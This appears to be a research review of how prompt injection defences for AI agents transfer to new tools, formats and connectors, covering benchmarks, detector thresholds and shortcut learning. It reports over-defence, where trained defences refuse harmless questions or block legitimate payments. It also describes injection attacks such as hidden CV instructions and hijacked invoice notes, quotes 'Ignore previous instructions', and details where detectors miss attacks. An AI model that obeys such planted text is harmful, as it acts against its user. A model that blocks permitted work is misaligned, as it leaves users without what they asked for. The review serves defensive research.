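# How well prompt injection defences transfer to new tools, data formats and connectors

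## How tools carry instructions into an AI agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which the attacker supplies text that the model follows as though the software's owner or user had written it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text in something the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or a file. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model follows the instruction.

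Prompt injection can do more damage when a language model runs as an agent, calling tools and reading their results in a loop until it has finished a user's task. Tools let an agent send messages, move files and pay people. Developers build defences against injection on one set of tools and then use them with others, including tools written after the defence was released. Whether a defence still works with a different tool depends on how that tool's text reaches the model.

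### The agent loop

Suppose a user has just connected an invoice tool to an agent and types "pay the December bill". Roughly this happens:

1. The software around the model assembles the model's input. It puts in the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a schema for each tool (its name, its description, its arguments and their types) and the user's request.
2. The model produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the invoice tool and fills in an argument such as the month.
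3. The software executes the call. The model itself runs nothing.
4. The software turns the result into text and appends it to the model's input.
5. The model reads the whole input again, now longer, and decides what to do next: call the payment tool, call something else, or answer the user. Any new call starts the cycle again.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle in six steps, two of them optional (fetching documents from a database, and reasoning before acting). The paper says that ordinary programs have separate interfaces for different kinds of input, while an agent keeps everything in a single memory, with separators between the parts.

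In the example, step 4 might append this:

```
{"amount": 184.20,
 "due_date": "2026-12-18",
 "payee": "Northside Energy",
 "note": "Please quote customer number 20731 with your payment."}
```

The note is an instruction, and a harmless one that the agent probably ought to follow.

### Why position does not settle the matter

Developers tell the model that whatever arrives in step 4 is data by wrapping each part of the input in role tags, which label it as coming from the system, the user or a tool. They also train models to give the tool role the least authority. But the tags are only more text in the same stream. Liu (2026) writes in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that an agent cannot separate instructions from data "by position alone", and that text from a tool can redirect the model as easily as text the user typed.

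David C compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the visitor's text as a command. A language model has no engine that can be configured this way, because it only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from everything so far. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but no hard security boundary.

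Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a simple classifier to identify which role tag surrounded a passage from a model's internal activations. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in every role tag in turn, so the classifier could learn only the tags' own effect. They then wrapped user messages from 200 real conversations in tool tags. The classifier assigned 76–88% probability to "user" and never more than 20% to "tool", which suggests that the tags did not govern how the models represented the text. The experiment covered four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones. It also measured internal representations rather than behaviour, and many models do refuse planted instructions.

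Ye and colleagues conclude that current models mostly ignore injected commands because the commands resemble attacks seen in training, not because the models recognise the text as tool output. Such refusals may fail when the wording is unfamiliar, whereas refusals based on recognising tool output should carry over to tools the model has never seen.

### What is new about the invoice tool

The invoice example adapts an AgentDojo benchmark task in which the user asks the agent to pay the bill in the file "bill-december-2023.txt". Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentDyn* that an agent can plan both steps of that task, reading the file and then sending the money, before it opens anything. The invoice example keeps this plan but replaces the file with a newly attached connector, a packaged link between the agent and an outside service.

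The risk of injected instructions depends on who can write each field of the tool's output. The supplier writes the note, so that field is clearly exposed. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) made the same judgement field by field when they built the test cases for *InjecAgent*. In a tool that returns doctors' reviews, they treated the review's content as open to an attacker and the reviewer's name and rating as closed. The payee field is less clear. It looks like a name, but the supplier may choose it, and Liu planted test attacks in product names because marketplace sellers write them. The amount and the due date have types, so a program can reject a sentence in either field, but it can't tell whether an amount such as 184.20 is correct.

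An attacker need not make the agent call any extra tool. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks in which the agent makes the call the user wanted, but with arguments the attacker chose. These attacks target "param-open" tasks, in which the user names the action and leaves the details to the content the agent reads. A payment sent to the wrong account in this way can look normal from outside.

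An outsider can also write the tool's description. If the connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which servers describe and offer tools, whoever runs the server writes the description, and the model reads it in step 1, before any call.

The people who built the agent's defences did not have this tool's name or field names, and they may have worked with output in a different layout. They also have no record of what suppliers normally put in notes, so a defence might block a harmless line such as "please quote customer number 20731". Blocking harmless content or legitimate actions because they resemble an attack is called over-defence, and it can leave the user's bill unpaid, just as an attack might.

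### Four families of defence

Li, Wen and colleagues sort the published defences into four families, which differ in what they need to know about a new tool.

**Prompting** defences add words or markers to the input and change nothing else. The prompt sandwich repeats the user's request after every tool result. Spotlighting surrounds tool output with special delimiters so that the model treats it with more care. Neither method is specific to the invoice tool, so a developer can use them with any connector at no extra effort. But they work only to the extent that the model follows the added words or markers, and it is uncertain whether it will.

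**Detectors** are separate classifiers that read each tool output before it reaches the agent's model. If the detector flags an output, the software drops it, or stops the task and asks a person. The agent needs no changes, which Liu gives as the reason detectors are the easiest defence to adopt. A detector has learned from examples, though, and the question for the invoice tool is whether that JSON record looks enough like them. Three released detectors recur in the literature:

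- Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025 in two sizes, labels text "malicious" if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, according to the model card, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*.
- PIGuard, which Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, introduced under that earlier name, is a small classifier with public training data, built to stop false alarms on words such as "ignore" that are common in attacks.
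- ProtectAI v2, a 2024 classifier for English text only, scored 95.25% accuracy on 20,000 prompts from datasets outside its training set, by the company's own account in Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*.

**Model training** changes the agent's model so that it ignores instructions in data. StruQ splits the input into a user query and external data, then fine-tunes the model to answer only the query. SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which here rewards the model for choosing responses that follow the user over those that do not. *SecPO* (2026) puts trusted instructions in the user role and tool results in a separate "input" role. A trained defence can work with a new tool without extra setup, provided that the tool's output arrives in the role or field, and in the format, that the model was trained to treat as data.

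**System design** restricts what the agent may do, regardless of what it has read. Tool Filter removes tools that the user's task does not need. Progent enforces rules about which tools the agent may call, and updates them as the task goes on. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program and controls where untrusted data may flow. None of these has to recognise an injection, but Ma and colleagues point out that they need a clean specification of what the agent is supposed to do. For the invoice tool, a person or a system has to supply that specification and decide whether the payee's account number may come from the tool's output. Forbidding this blocks the user's own request, but allowing it lets a dishonest supplier pick the account.

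Researchers group the defences differently. Ma and colleagues classify the trained models as system design. Wang and colleagues surveyed 78 papers collected up to October 2025, 37 on attacks and 41 on defences. They place 18 of the defences at the text level (11 detectors and 7 prompting methods), 7 at the model level and 16 at the execution level, which corresponds to system design.

In the survey, Wang and colleagues also report that no defence they tested combines high trustworthiness (security plus the ability to explain a decision), high utility and low latency. They ran eight defences on tasks in which the agent's next action depends on what a tool returned. The four prompting methods stayed within about 6% of the undefended agent's running time but added little security. Among the system-level defences, Task Shield took about three times as long as the undefended agent. Progent was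 faster than the undefended agent only because it refused early, and it completed fewer than 30% of tasks. The experiment used only one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and none of the eight defences was a trained classifier or a specially trained model, so two of the four families remain largely untested. For a new connector, it may matter more that, from reading the papers, they judge 34 of the 41 defences unable to serve tasks that depend on tool output in this way. Such tasks include taking an account number from one tool's output and passing it to the next tool, as the bill requires.

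### Three benchmarks

Most published results come from a few test collections, and these differ in how much of the loop they reproduce.

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, a benchmark that has no tools. It gives a model an email, a web page, a table, a news article or a piece of code, with an instruction planted at the start, middle or end, and scores the reply. It has 250 attacker goals and 86,250 test prompts. Half of the attack types are for training defences and the other half for testing them, so defences can be tested on unfamiliar attacks, though always in familiar kinds of document.

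InjecAgent adds tools but tests only a single step. Zhan and colleagues wrote 17 user requests, each using a different tool whose output an outsider could alter, and 62 attacker instructions, 30 to harm the user directly and 32 to steal data. Pairing every request with every instruction gives 1,054 cases. Each case starts just after the tool has returned the poisoned output, and the benchmark records what the agent does next.

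*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on the whole loop of calling tools and acting on the results, using simulated office, Slack, travel and banking accounts. It pairs 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases, though *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs. Fixed checks on the state of the accounts, such as whether money has left, determine the outcome. According to Li, Wen and colleagues, an average AgentDojo task offers the agent about 20 tools and takes three or four steps.

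### How researchers keep score

**Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If researchers plant an instruction in 50 invoices and the agent pays the attacker 6 times, the ASR is 12%. **Utility** is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack present. If the agent correctly pays 30 of 40 bills, its utility is 75%. ASR should be read alongside utility, because an agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero. Debenedetti and colleagues saw a milder form of this among undefended models, where the weaker ones were often harder to attack, possibly because they could not carry out the attacker's task even when they tried.

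A detector's **false-positive rate (FPR)** is the share of harmless inputs it flags, so 10 flags on 200 clean invoices is an FPR of 5%. These errors add up because an agent reads several outputs per task. If a task involves five outputs and the errors are independent, a 5% FPR interrupts about 23% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.95⁵), and a 1% FPR interrupts about 5%. Attacks are also rare in normal use. If 10 out of 10,000 outputs carry an injection, a detector with a 5% FPR raises about 500 false alarms and catches at most 10 attacks.

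**Detection at 1% FPR** is the share of injections a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs. A detector gives each input a score, and its owner chooses the threshold score above which it raises an alarm. If the threshold is set so that only 2 of the 200 clean invoices trigger an alarm, and 45 of 60 injections still do, detection at 1% FPR is 75%. Researchers usually have the clean examples when they choose the threshold. Liu chose it on the same harmless outputs used for the evaluation, and says that this favours the detectors, since in deployment the threshold has to be fixed in advance. A newly connected tool may not yet have produced any clean outputs for setting the threshold.

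## What counts as unseen, and how transfer is tested

Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs developers used to build a defence and the inputs it receives in use. A newly connected invoice tool can introduce several such differences at once. Published tests on "unseen" data usually vary only some of them, so a good score may be a poor guide to how well the defence will work with that tool.

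### Six things that can be new

| What is new | What it means | With the invoice tool |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the tool does | The agent has read email before but has never handled bills |
| Schema | The tool's name, description, arguments and types | `get_invoice(month)` becomes `fetch_statement(period, account_id)` |
| Serialisation | How software writes the tool's result out as text | A plain sentence becomes a JSON record |
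| Channel | The route by which attacker text reaches the model | The attack sits in the tool's description instead of its output |
| Attack wording | How the planted instruction reads | "Ignore previous instructions" becomes a polite payment note |
| Attacker's goal | What the attacker wants the agent to do | The attacker wants the address book instead of money |

New attack wording and goals change only the attacks, but a new function, schema or serialisation also changes harmless traffic, so it can cause false alarms as well as missed attacks.

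A detector can be sensitive to the goal of an injected instruction in particular, although goal and wording tend to change together. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) planted instructions with two kinds of goal at the same positions in the same emails and tables from the BIPIA benchmark. At a single fixed threshold, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 22% of the instructions that inserted scams or misinformation and 69% of those that changed the form of the model's answer, for instance by making it reply in emoji.

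### A renamed tool, a new format, a new server

Whether a tool counts as new depends on which part of it the defence reads.

If the invoice tool gets a new name but does the same job and returns the same text, only its schema has changed. A detector that reads tool outputs has the same input as before, but one that counts calls by tool name no longer recognises the tool. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studied detectors that read the log of an agent's tool calls after a session has ended. One of its tests amounts to renaming tools, because it masked a random share of the familiar tool names and kept the domain the same. Once fewer than about half of the calls had a recognisable name, the ranking of the detectors reversed. This happened because one detector represented every unknown tool by a single placeholder, and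 no training session contained an unknown tool, so training never adjusted the placeholder's value. Hiding 20% of the tool names during training removed that detector's reversal.

A tool may keep its name and arguments but return JSON where it used to return a sentence. This doesn't affect a program that checks the arguments of the agent's next call, but it may be the largest change of all for a text classifier trained on prose. A researcher who splits the data by tool would still label the new format "seen". In a replay study of detectors, Liu found that where a detector works depends on the kind of text it was trained on, not on whether it has been exposed to the same attack phrases before.

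A new server with a familiar function is the hardest of these cases to classify. Suppose a second accounting firm offers an MCP server that also fetches invoices. The tool's name, description, field names and layout are probably all new, and a different party wrote the description and decides which fields outsiders can fill. The tool counts as seen if classified by function but unseen if classified by name. The reverse also happens, since two servers can each offer a tool called `search` that does quite different things.

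Abbasi and colleagues count by name. Their measure, tool coverage, is a simple fraction:

```
                 test calls whose tool name occurs in the harmless training sessions
tool coverage = ---------------------------------------------------------------------

all test calls
```

Zero coverage guarantees new names but not new functions, and it doesn't measure whether the serialisation or channel is new.

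### What each test protocol licenses

Most transfer tests report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUC equals the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold, so a detector with a high AUC can still perform badly at the one its owner picks.

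The protocols differ in what researchers keep out of training.

| Protocol | Kept out of training | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Individual samples | The detector works on more data from the same sources |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | Every sample from one source | It works on another collection, whose tools and attack wording may or may not be new |
| Leave-one-attack-family-out | One kind of attack | It catches an unfamiliar attack in familiar surroundings |
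| Tool-disjoint | Every tool that occurs in the test | It copes with new tools, possibly under familiar attack templates and output formats |
| Cross-benchmark | Everything from the test benchmark | It copes with all the changes between the two benchmarks together |

A random split is the weakest of these. Abbasi and colleagues cite an earlier detector study, *MCPShield*, in which random splits raised AUC by up to 25.8 points over splits that kept each task entirely in either the training or the test data. The detector's inputs included the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the response, which together identified the task. When the same task appeared in both training and test data, the detector could classify test examples correctly just by recognising the task.

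Holding out a dataset does not guarantee that its tools are new to the defence. Two benchmarks may both have an agent that reads email and sends money, so holding one out tests new attack wording on largely familiar tools. Many injection datasets contain only typed prompts and no tools. Researchers can also hold out tools within a single dataset, but the attack templates, simulator and output format then stay the same. A claim about new connectors therefore needs a tool-disjoint or cross-benchmark test, preferably with a count of how many tools the training and test sets share.

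Such tests are rare. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent logs. None held out every test tool, and six had no test on a second benchmark or source. Their search was not systematic, so they may have missed some evaluations.

### Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out study

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much results for malicious-prompt classifiers differ between a random split and leave-one-dataset-out testing. TaskTracker, the closest earlier detector, was tested on held-out types of attack, but these came from the same datasets it was trained on.

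Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, indirect injections, and ordinary prompts and emails. The three indirect-injection sets are BIPIA, InjecAgent and LLMail, which contains attacks in the bodies of emails.

The classifiers are linear probes, which read a language model's activations without changing the model. Fomin feeds a sample to the model and records the activations at the last token of the user's message. In the main set-up, these are the 4,096 activations from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression then learns one weight per activation and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the sample is malicious.

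For each dataset Dᵢ, Fomin trains a probe on all the others and tests it on Dᵢ:

```
LODO_i = Metric( f trained on every dataset except D_i ,  tested on D_i )
```

Fomin merges one small dataset with a larger one because they share a system prompt and an aim, which leaves 17 rounds. The results are compared with those from five-fold cross-validation, which randomly splits the samples into five parts and uses each part once as test data.

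| Model | AUC, random split | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

An AUC of 0.996 means that the probe ranks about 0.4% of attack–harmless pairs in the wrong order. At 0.912, it misranks nearly 9%, roughly twenty times as many. This difference did not appear on the official test sets that come with six of the datasets. The Llama probe scored 0.997 on those because the samples came from the same sources as the training data.

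The averages hide large differences between datasets. When Fomin held out jayavibhav, a mixed collection of jailbreaks and instruction hijacks, from training, accuracy on it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Accuracy on safeguard, another mixed collection, fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The Enron corpus of business emails contains no attacks, so every email the probe flags is a false alarm. The probe flagged under 1% of Enron emails when its training data included emails from that corpus, and about 17% when it didn't. A 17% false alarm rate would make the probe close to unusable for an agent that reads office mail.

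InjecAgent is the dataset that most resembles a new connector. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B that had not been trained on InjecAgent caught 98.9% of its attacks, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on which layer Fomin read.

The 98.9% is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because the study doesn't measure how often the probe would flag a clean tool response. The benchmark's tool responses come from InjecAgent, whose 1,054 samples are all attacks, and the five wholly harmless datasets consist of emails and ordinary prompts. A probe that had learned nothing about injection could score near 100% on InjecAgent by flagging every tool-formatted conversation, or near zero by treating that format as harmless.

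Fomin also held out whole categories of attack. Detection of harmful requests fell by 26.5 points, because the two datasets in that category are similar and training on each had improved detection on the other. Detection of indirect injection fell by less than one point on average, and detection on LLMail improved by 9.9 points. Training on some of the three indirect-injection datasets apparently did little to improve detection on the others, although all three carry the same label.

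Fomin's method of calculating AUC may exaggerate the headline gap. An AUC needs both attacks and harmless text, but 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one or the other, so Fomin pools the scores from all rounds into one ranking. Each round uses a different probe. If one probe's scores run lower than another's, the pooled AUC falls even where each probe ranks its own dataset well. Pooling can't explain the whole gap, since the gap averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes. Fomin also chose the layer for each model by its leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, which slightly inflates the held-out results, making the gap look smaller.

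Fomin lists three further limits. The method needs access to a model's activations, which closed commercial models do not provide. It measures static shift, not robustness to adaptive attackers. Each result also depends on which datasets are in the pool. If they were built by the same method, leave-one-dataset-out testing will understate the drop in performance after deployment.

### Shortcuts

A classifier takes whatever route separates its training labels. If every Enron email in the training data is harmless and every WildJailbreak prompt is an attack, then recognising the source gives the right answer without any notion of what an attack is. Fomin calls such features dataset shortcuts. They come easily, because the sources are easy to tell apart. A classifier asked to name the dataset from the activations was right 89.1% of the time, and 96.6% of the time from a sparse-autoencoder representation,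 against 5.6% for guessing. (A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept.)

To find the shortcuts, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, wⱼ, with its weight when dataset i was missing from training:

```
r_j = min over i of ( w_j without dataset i  /  w_j )
```

A feature's retention is near 1 if it keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out, near 0 if its weight came from a single dataset, and negative if its weight changes sign. When features with retention below 0.5 are counted as shortcuts, they make up 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma. The share depends on the cut-off, rising on Llama from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

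Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts separated attacks from harmless text poorly, so a simple check would have caught them. The other six were active much more often on attacks and looked like real attack features. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out.

Removing all 14 shortcut features changed AUC by just 0.1 points, because other features compensated for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. They are a measurable symptom of the gap, and removing them does not close it.

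Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in held-out performance (points) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training that penalises activations from which the dataset can be guessed | +0.4, unstable between runs |
| Projecting out the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting samples by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
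| Weighting by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless samples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these methods comes close to closing the gap. The most informative result is from projection, which removes directions that identify the dataset. It raised detection on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, while removing 16 random directions did almost nothing. Some of the directions that identify the dataset therefore seem to also identify attacks, so removing them loses some of the information needed for detection. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively and leaves open that better settings exist, particularly for adversarial training.

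Models fine-tuned to resist injection also learn shortcuts. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama 3 and Mistral on attack-free input, changing one surface feature at a time.

The test of position put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the StruQ version of Llama 3 refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second questions. The undefended model refused 0.5% and 4%. Mistral with SecAlign went from 1.1% to 89.6%. Part of this may be intended, since both methods train a model to disregard instructions that arrive after the user's request. But tool outputs always arrive after that request, so a model that behaves this way might resist an injection there and also ignore the supplier's harmless request to quote a customer number.

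In the wording test, inserting one term common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", into a harmless prompt raised false refusals by up to 50%, while a random technical term of similar length had no such effect. In the topic test, accuracy fell by up to 40% on subjects absent from the defence's training data. The topic result is most relevant to new connectors, because their harmless text is likely to be about something the training data never covered.

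In Biswas's tests, a detector trained on standalone prompts flagged nearly every document from outside its training domain, harmless or not. It was using a cruder shortcut, flagging documents because they were unfamiliar, and Biswas dropped it from the study.

ProtectAI v2, one of the released detectors, has the opposite weakness. It gave harmless-sounding planted instructions an average attack probability of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 inside a document. Length does not explain the drop, because the same instructions scored 0.60 when surrounded by 600 characters of meaningless padding and 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text. This detector may therefore be less likely to flag instructions planted in a tool output that reads like an ordinary business document.

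### Carrying a threshold to new data

Ranking is only half of what has to transfer. The threshold, fixed in advance, has to suit the new tool's data as well.

Biswas directly tested how well injection detectors transfer to new data. For each of three released detectors, Biswas set the threshold at which 1% of the harmless prompts in one public dataset, deepset, raised an alarm. Biswas then applied the same thresholds to BIPIA's emails and tables, and to NotInject, Li and Liu's set of harmless prompts full of words such as "ignore". The fourth detector was Qwen2.5-7B, a general model asked whether the text contained an injection. The attacks in this test were BIPIA's "hijack" instructions, which change the form of the model's answer.

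| Detector | False alarms, BIPIA documents | False alarms, NotInject | Hijacks missed, frozen threshold | Hijacks missed, re-tuned threshold | AUC on hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 39.7% | 46.0% | 69.3% | 99.3% | 0.42 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 14.5% | 19.2% | 69.3% | 96.0% | 0.63 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 2.7% | 13.0% | 96.7% | 100% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.1% | 2.9% | 80.5% | not reported | 0.91 |

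With a threshold meant to give a 1% false alarm rate, ProtectAI v2 had a rate of nearly 40% on the new documents and still missed most of the hijacks.

The re-tuned column shows the miss rate when the threshold is set to hold false alarms to 1% on the new documents. Re-tuning raised the miss rate for ProtectAI v2. It scored harmless documents so high that the threshold had to rise to the maximum, so almost nothing was flagged as an attack. Its AUC of 0.42 means that it ranked harmless documents above attacks slightly more often than the reverse, and changing the threshold does not change that ranking.

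Qwen's problem was instead that its threshold was too strict. With an AUC of 0.91, it separated hijacks from harmless documents quite well, but its false-alarm rate was 0.1%, well below the 1% allowed. A few hundred clean outputs from the new tool might be enough to correct a threshold like this, whereas ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2 would need retraining.

When the released detectors missed an attack, they typically gave it an attack probability below 0.01, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person for review would not have sent these.

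The evidence is narrow because all 150 hijack instructions come from one benchmark and appear at the end of a document, and the threshold comes from a single source. Even before any shift, the three released detectors missed 53–84% of the attacks in deepset itself at a 1% false alarm rate. The design is a sound test of moving a threshold to new data, but the exact miss rates would probably be different for invoices.

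Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested whether the detector that performs best on one kind of data also performs best on another. They trained a range of classifiers on 694 prompts and chose thresholds on separate prompts from the same sources. They then ran the classifiers on three new test sets without changing the classifiers or thresholds. Their main score was macro-F1. F1 combines precision (the share of a class's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of that class's prompts that are found), and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for attacks and harmless prompts.

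A different method scored highest on each test set. DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language-model classifier, scored highest on harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions, with 0.75. A method that only counts words and word pairs scored 0.81 on injections mixed with NotInject prompts, compared with 0.73 for DeBERTa. A method that combines sentence embeddings with hand-written rules had the top score of 0.73 on Qualifire, a larger set of standard injections.

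ProtectAI v2, run through the LLM Guard toolkit, was just as uneven. It scored 0.72 on Qualifire, close to the best, but 0.45 on the set with NotInject prompts, where its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was zero. The Qualifire result alone gave no reason to expect such poor performance on the other set.

At a 1% false positive rate, detection fell further than the main score suggests. DeBERTa caught 74% of attacks on data from its training sources, but only 34%, 35% and 10% on the three new sets. These figures are optimistic because Akinrele and Gowda in effect chose the threshold for each test set using that set's own results. They had little choice, because their validation data held only 41 harmless prompts, too few to estimate a 1% rate. The study shows that detector rankings are unstable, but its training set is small and none of its data comes from tools, so it doesn't show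 how these detectors would handle a connector.

Fomin saw the same instability in the probes. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav, so a default of 0.5 suits few of the datasets.

### Checking that the tools are new

A paper that reports results on held-out tools should be able to show that those tools differ from the ones in training. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) checked this in *ToolSafe*. They trained a guard model, TS-Guard, that reads the user's request, the agent's history and the tool descriptions, and rates each proposed tool call as safe, controversial or unsafe before it runs.

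The training data comes from AgentAlign, a safety-training set with 7,485 tools, and from three of the ten domains in Agent Security Bench (ASB), such as academic search and system administration. The test data comes from ASB's other seven domains, from AgentDojo, and from AgentHarm, in which the harmful requests come from the user. The design therefore tests transfer both to new domains within ASB and to other benchmarks.

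The audit used an embedding model to convert each tool description into a vector. It then matched each test sample to the most similar training sample by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical text. It repeated this for the users' instructions, and for instructions and descriptions together. The results for tool descriptions alone matter most here.

| Training data → test data | Average similarity to nearest training sample | Highest | Test samples below 0.80 |
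|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, three domains → ASB, seven domains | 0.76 | 0.84 | 81% |
| ASB, three domains → AgentDojo | 0.60 | 0.66 | 100% |
| AgentAlign → AgentDojo | 0.79 | 0.89 | 41% |
| AgentAlign → AgentHarm | 0.82 | 0.89 | 32% |

The average within the training data is 0.999. Mou and colleagues treat anything below 0.9 as free of leakage, and every test description is below that threshold.

The audit rules out copied tools, but it is less clear whether it shows that the tools' functions are new. About 59% of the AgentDojo samples have a neighbour in AgentAlign with a similarity of 0.80 or above, and some of AgentAlign's 7,485 tools probably send email or move money. AgentDojo may therefore be closer to the "new server, familiar function" case than to a test of a kind of tool new to the guard.

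Textual distance doesn't predict difficulty either. Biswas trained a classifier to tell the attacks in deepset from those in each of the other test sets. It did so almost perfectly for every set, including the jailbreak prompts that the detectors handled well. This kind of audit can show that the test data differ from the training data, but not that the difference matters to the defence.

TS-Guard did well on the held-out tools. With "controversial" ratings counted as alarms, it caught 94% of the unsafe calls in ASB's seven new domains and 89% of those in AgentDojo. It also flagged 64 of AgentDojo's 868 safe calls, or 7%, a figure calculated from the published accuracy. GPT-4o, given the same prompt, caught every unsafe AgentDojo call but flagged about 62% of the safe ones.

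TS-Guard's results on AgentDojo also depend on whether its middle rating, "controversial", counts as safe or unsafe. Counting it as safe lowers detection from 89% to 53% and false alarms from 7% to under 1%. AgentDojo has no controversial category, so its labels are the same either way, and the drop in detection means that TS-Guard gave more than a third of the unsafe calls the middle rating. When that rating counts as safe, GPT-4o and an untrained Qwen3-8B both balance precision and detection better than TS-Guard, so TS-Guard leads on AgentDojo only if operators treat "controversial" as unsafe.

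Abbasi and colleagues got a much worse result from a similar transfer. They trained their log-reading detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions, and tested them on recorded AgentDojo runs. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift. None of the trained detectors ranked the runs better than chance, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them reached 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so the AgentDojo runs do contain a signal that it can learn.

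The tools, the software that generated the sessions, the construction of the attacks and the meaning of the labels all changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects. One agent model also accounts for 81% of the hijacked runs. Still, AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that prompts a general language model to compare the agent's actions with the user's request, scored 0.930 on the same runs without training on either benchmark. TS-Guard is also built on a general language model and reads the user's request. These shared features may explain why both transferred when small classifiers of tool names and call patterns did not, but no one has tested that explanation in isolation.

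At least one trained detector reportedly performs very well on a separate benchmark. *AlignSentinel* (2026) describes a classifier that uses a language model's attention patterns, and reports near-perfect detection on the tool-use part of IHEval. The more IHEval's tools, formats and attack templates differ from the classifier's training data, the more strongly this result suggests that the classifier would work with a new connector. A similarity audit and a count of shared tools would help to measure that difference.

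## Detectors screening the outputs of agent tools

The transfer tests by Biswas, Fomin, and Akinrele and Gowda mostly used prompts, emails and tables, which don't look much like the records a tool returns to an agent. In October 2026 Liu tested fifteen released detectors, and two general language models acting as judges, on outputs from two agent benchmarks and on BIPIA's documents.

### Tool outputs with known labels

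Measuring false alarms requires outputs known to be harmless. For each user task, AgentDojo supplies the sequence of tool calls that solves it. Liu ran these calls directly in the simulated accounts, without a language model, and recorded each result exactly as the agent would read it. This gave 339 outputs from 97 tasks, all harmless because no attack had been planted.

To get injected outputs, Liu planted an attack in every place AgentDojo allows one and repeated the calls from the clean run. Outputs that differ from the clean run count as injected, and the rest count as harmless. For example, an attack added to the note on the December bill changes the output of the invoice lookup but not that of a balance lookup.

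Liu first tried to label the outputs by searching them for the attack's text. This failed because AgentDojo writes outputs in YAML, a plain-text format of keys and values, and re-wraps long lines. The search labelled every output containing one particular multi-line attack as harmless, which would have made correct detections look like false alarms.

The other agent benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), is unrelated to security. It simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, the agent calls Python functions that read and change JSON databases, and the score depends on whether the final database matches the annotated goal. The original paper describes 165 tasks. Liu replayed 675, which produced 1,533 harmless outputs.

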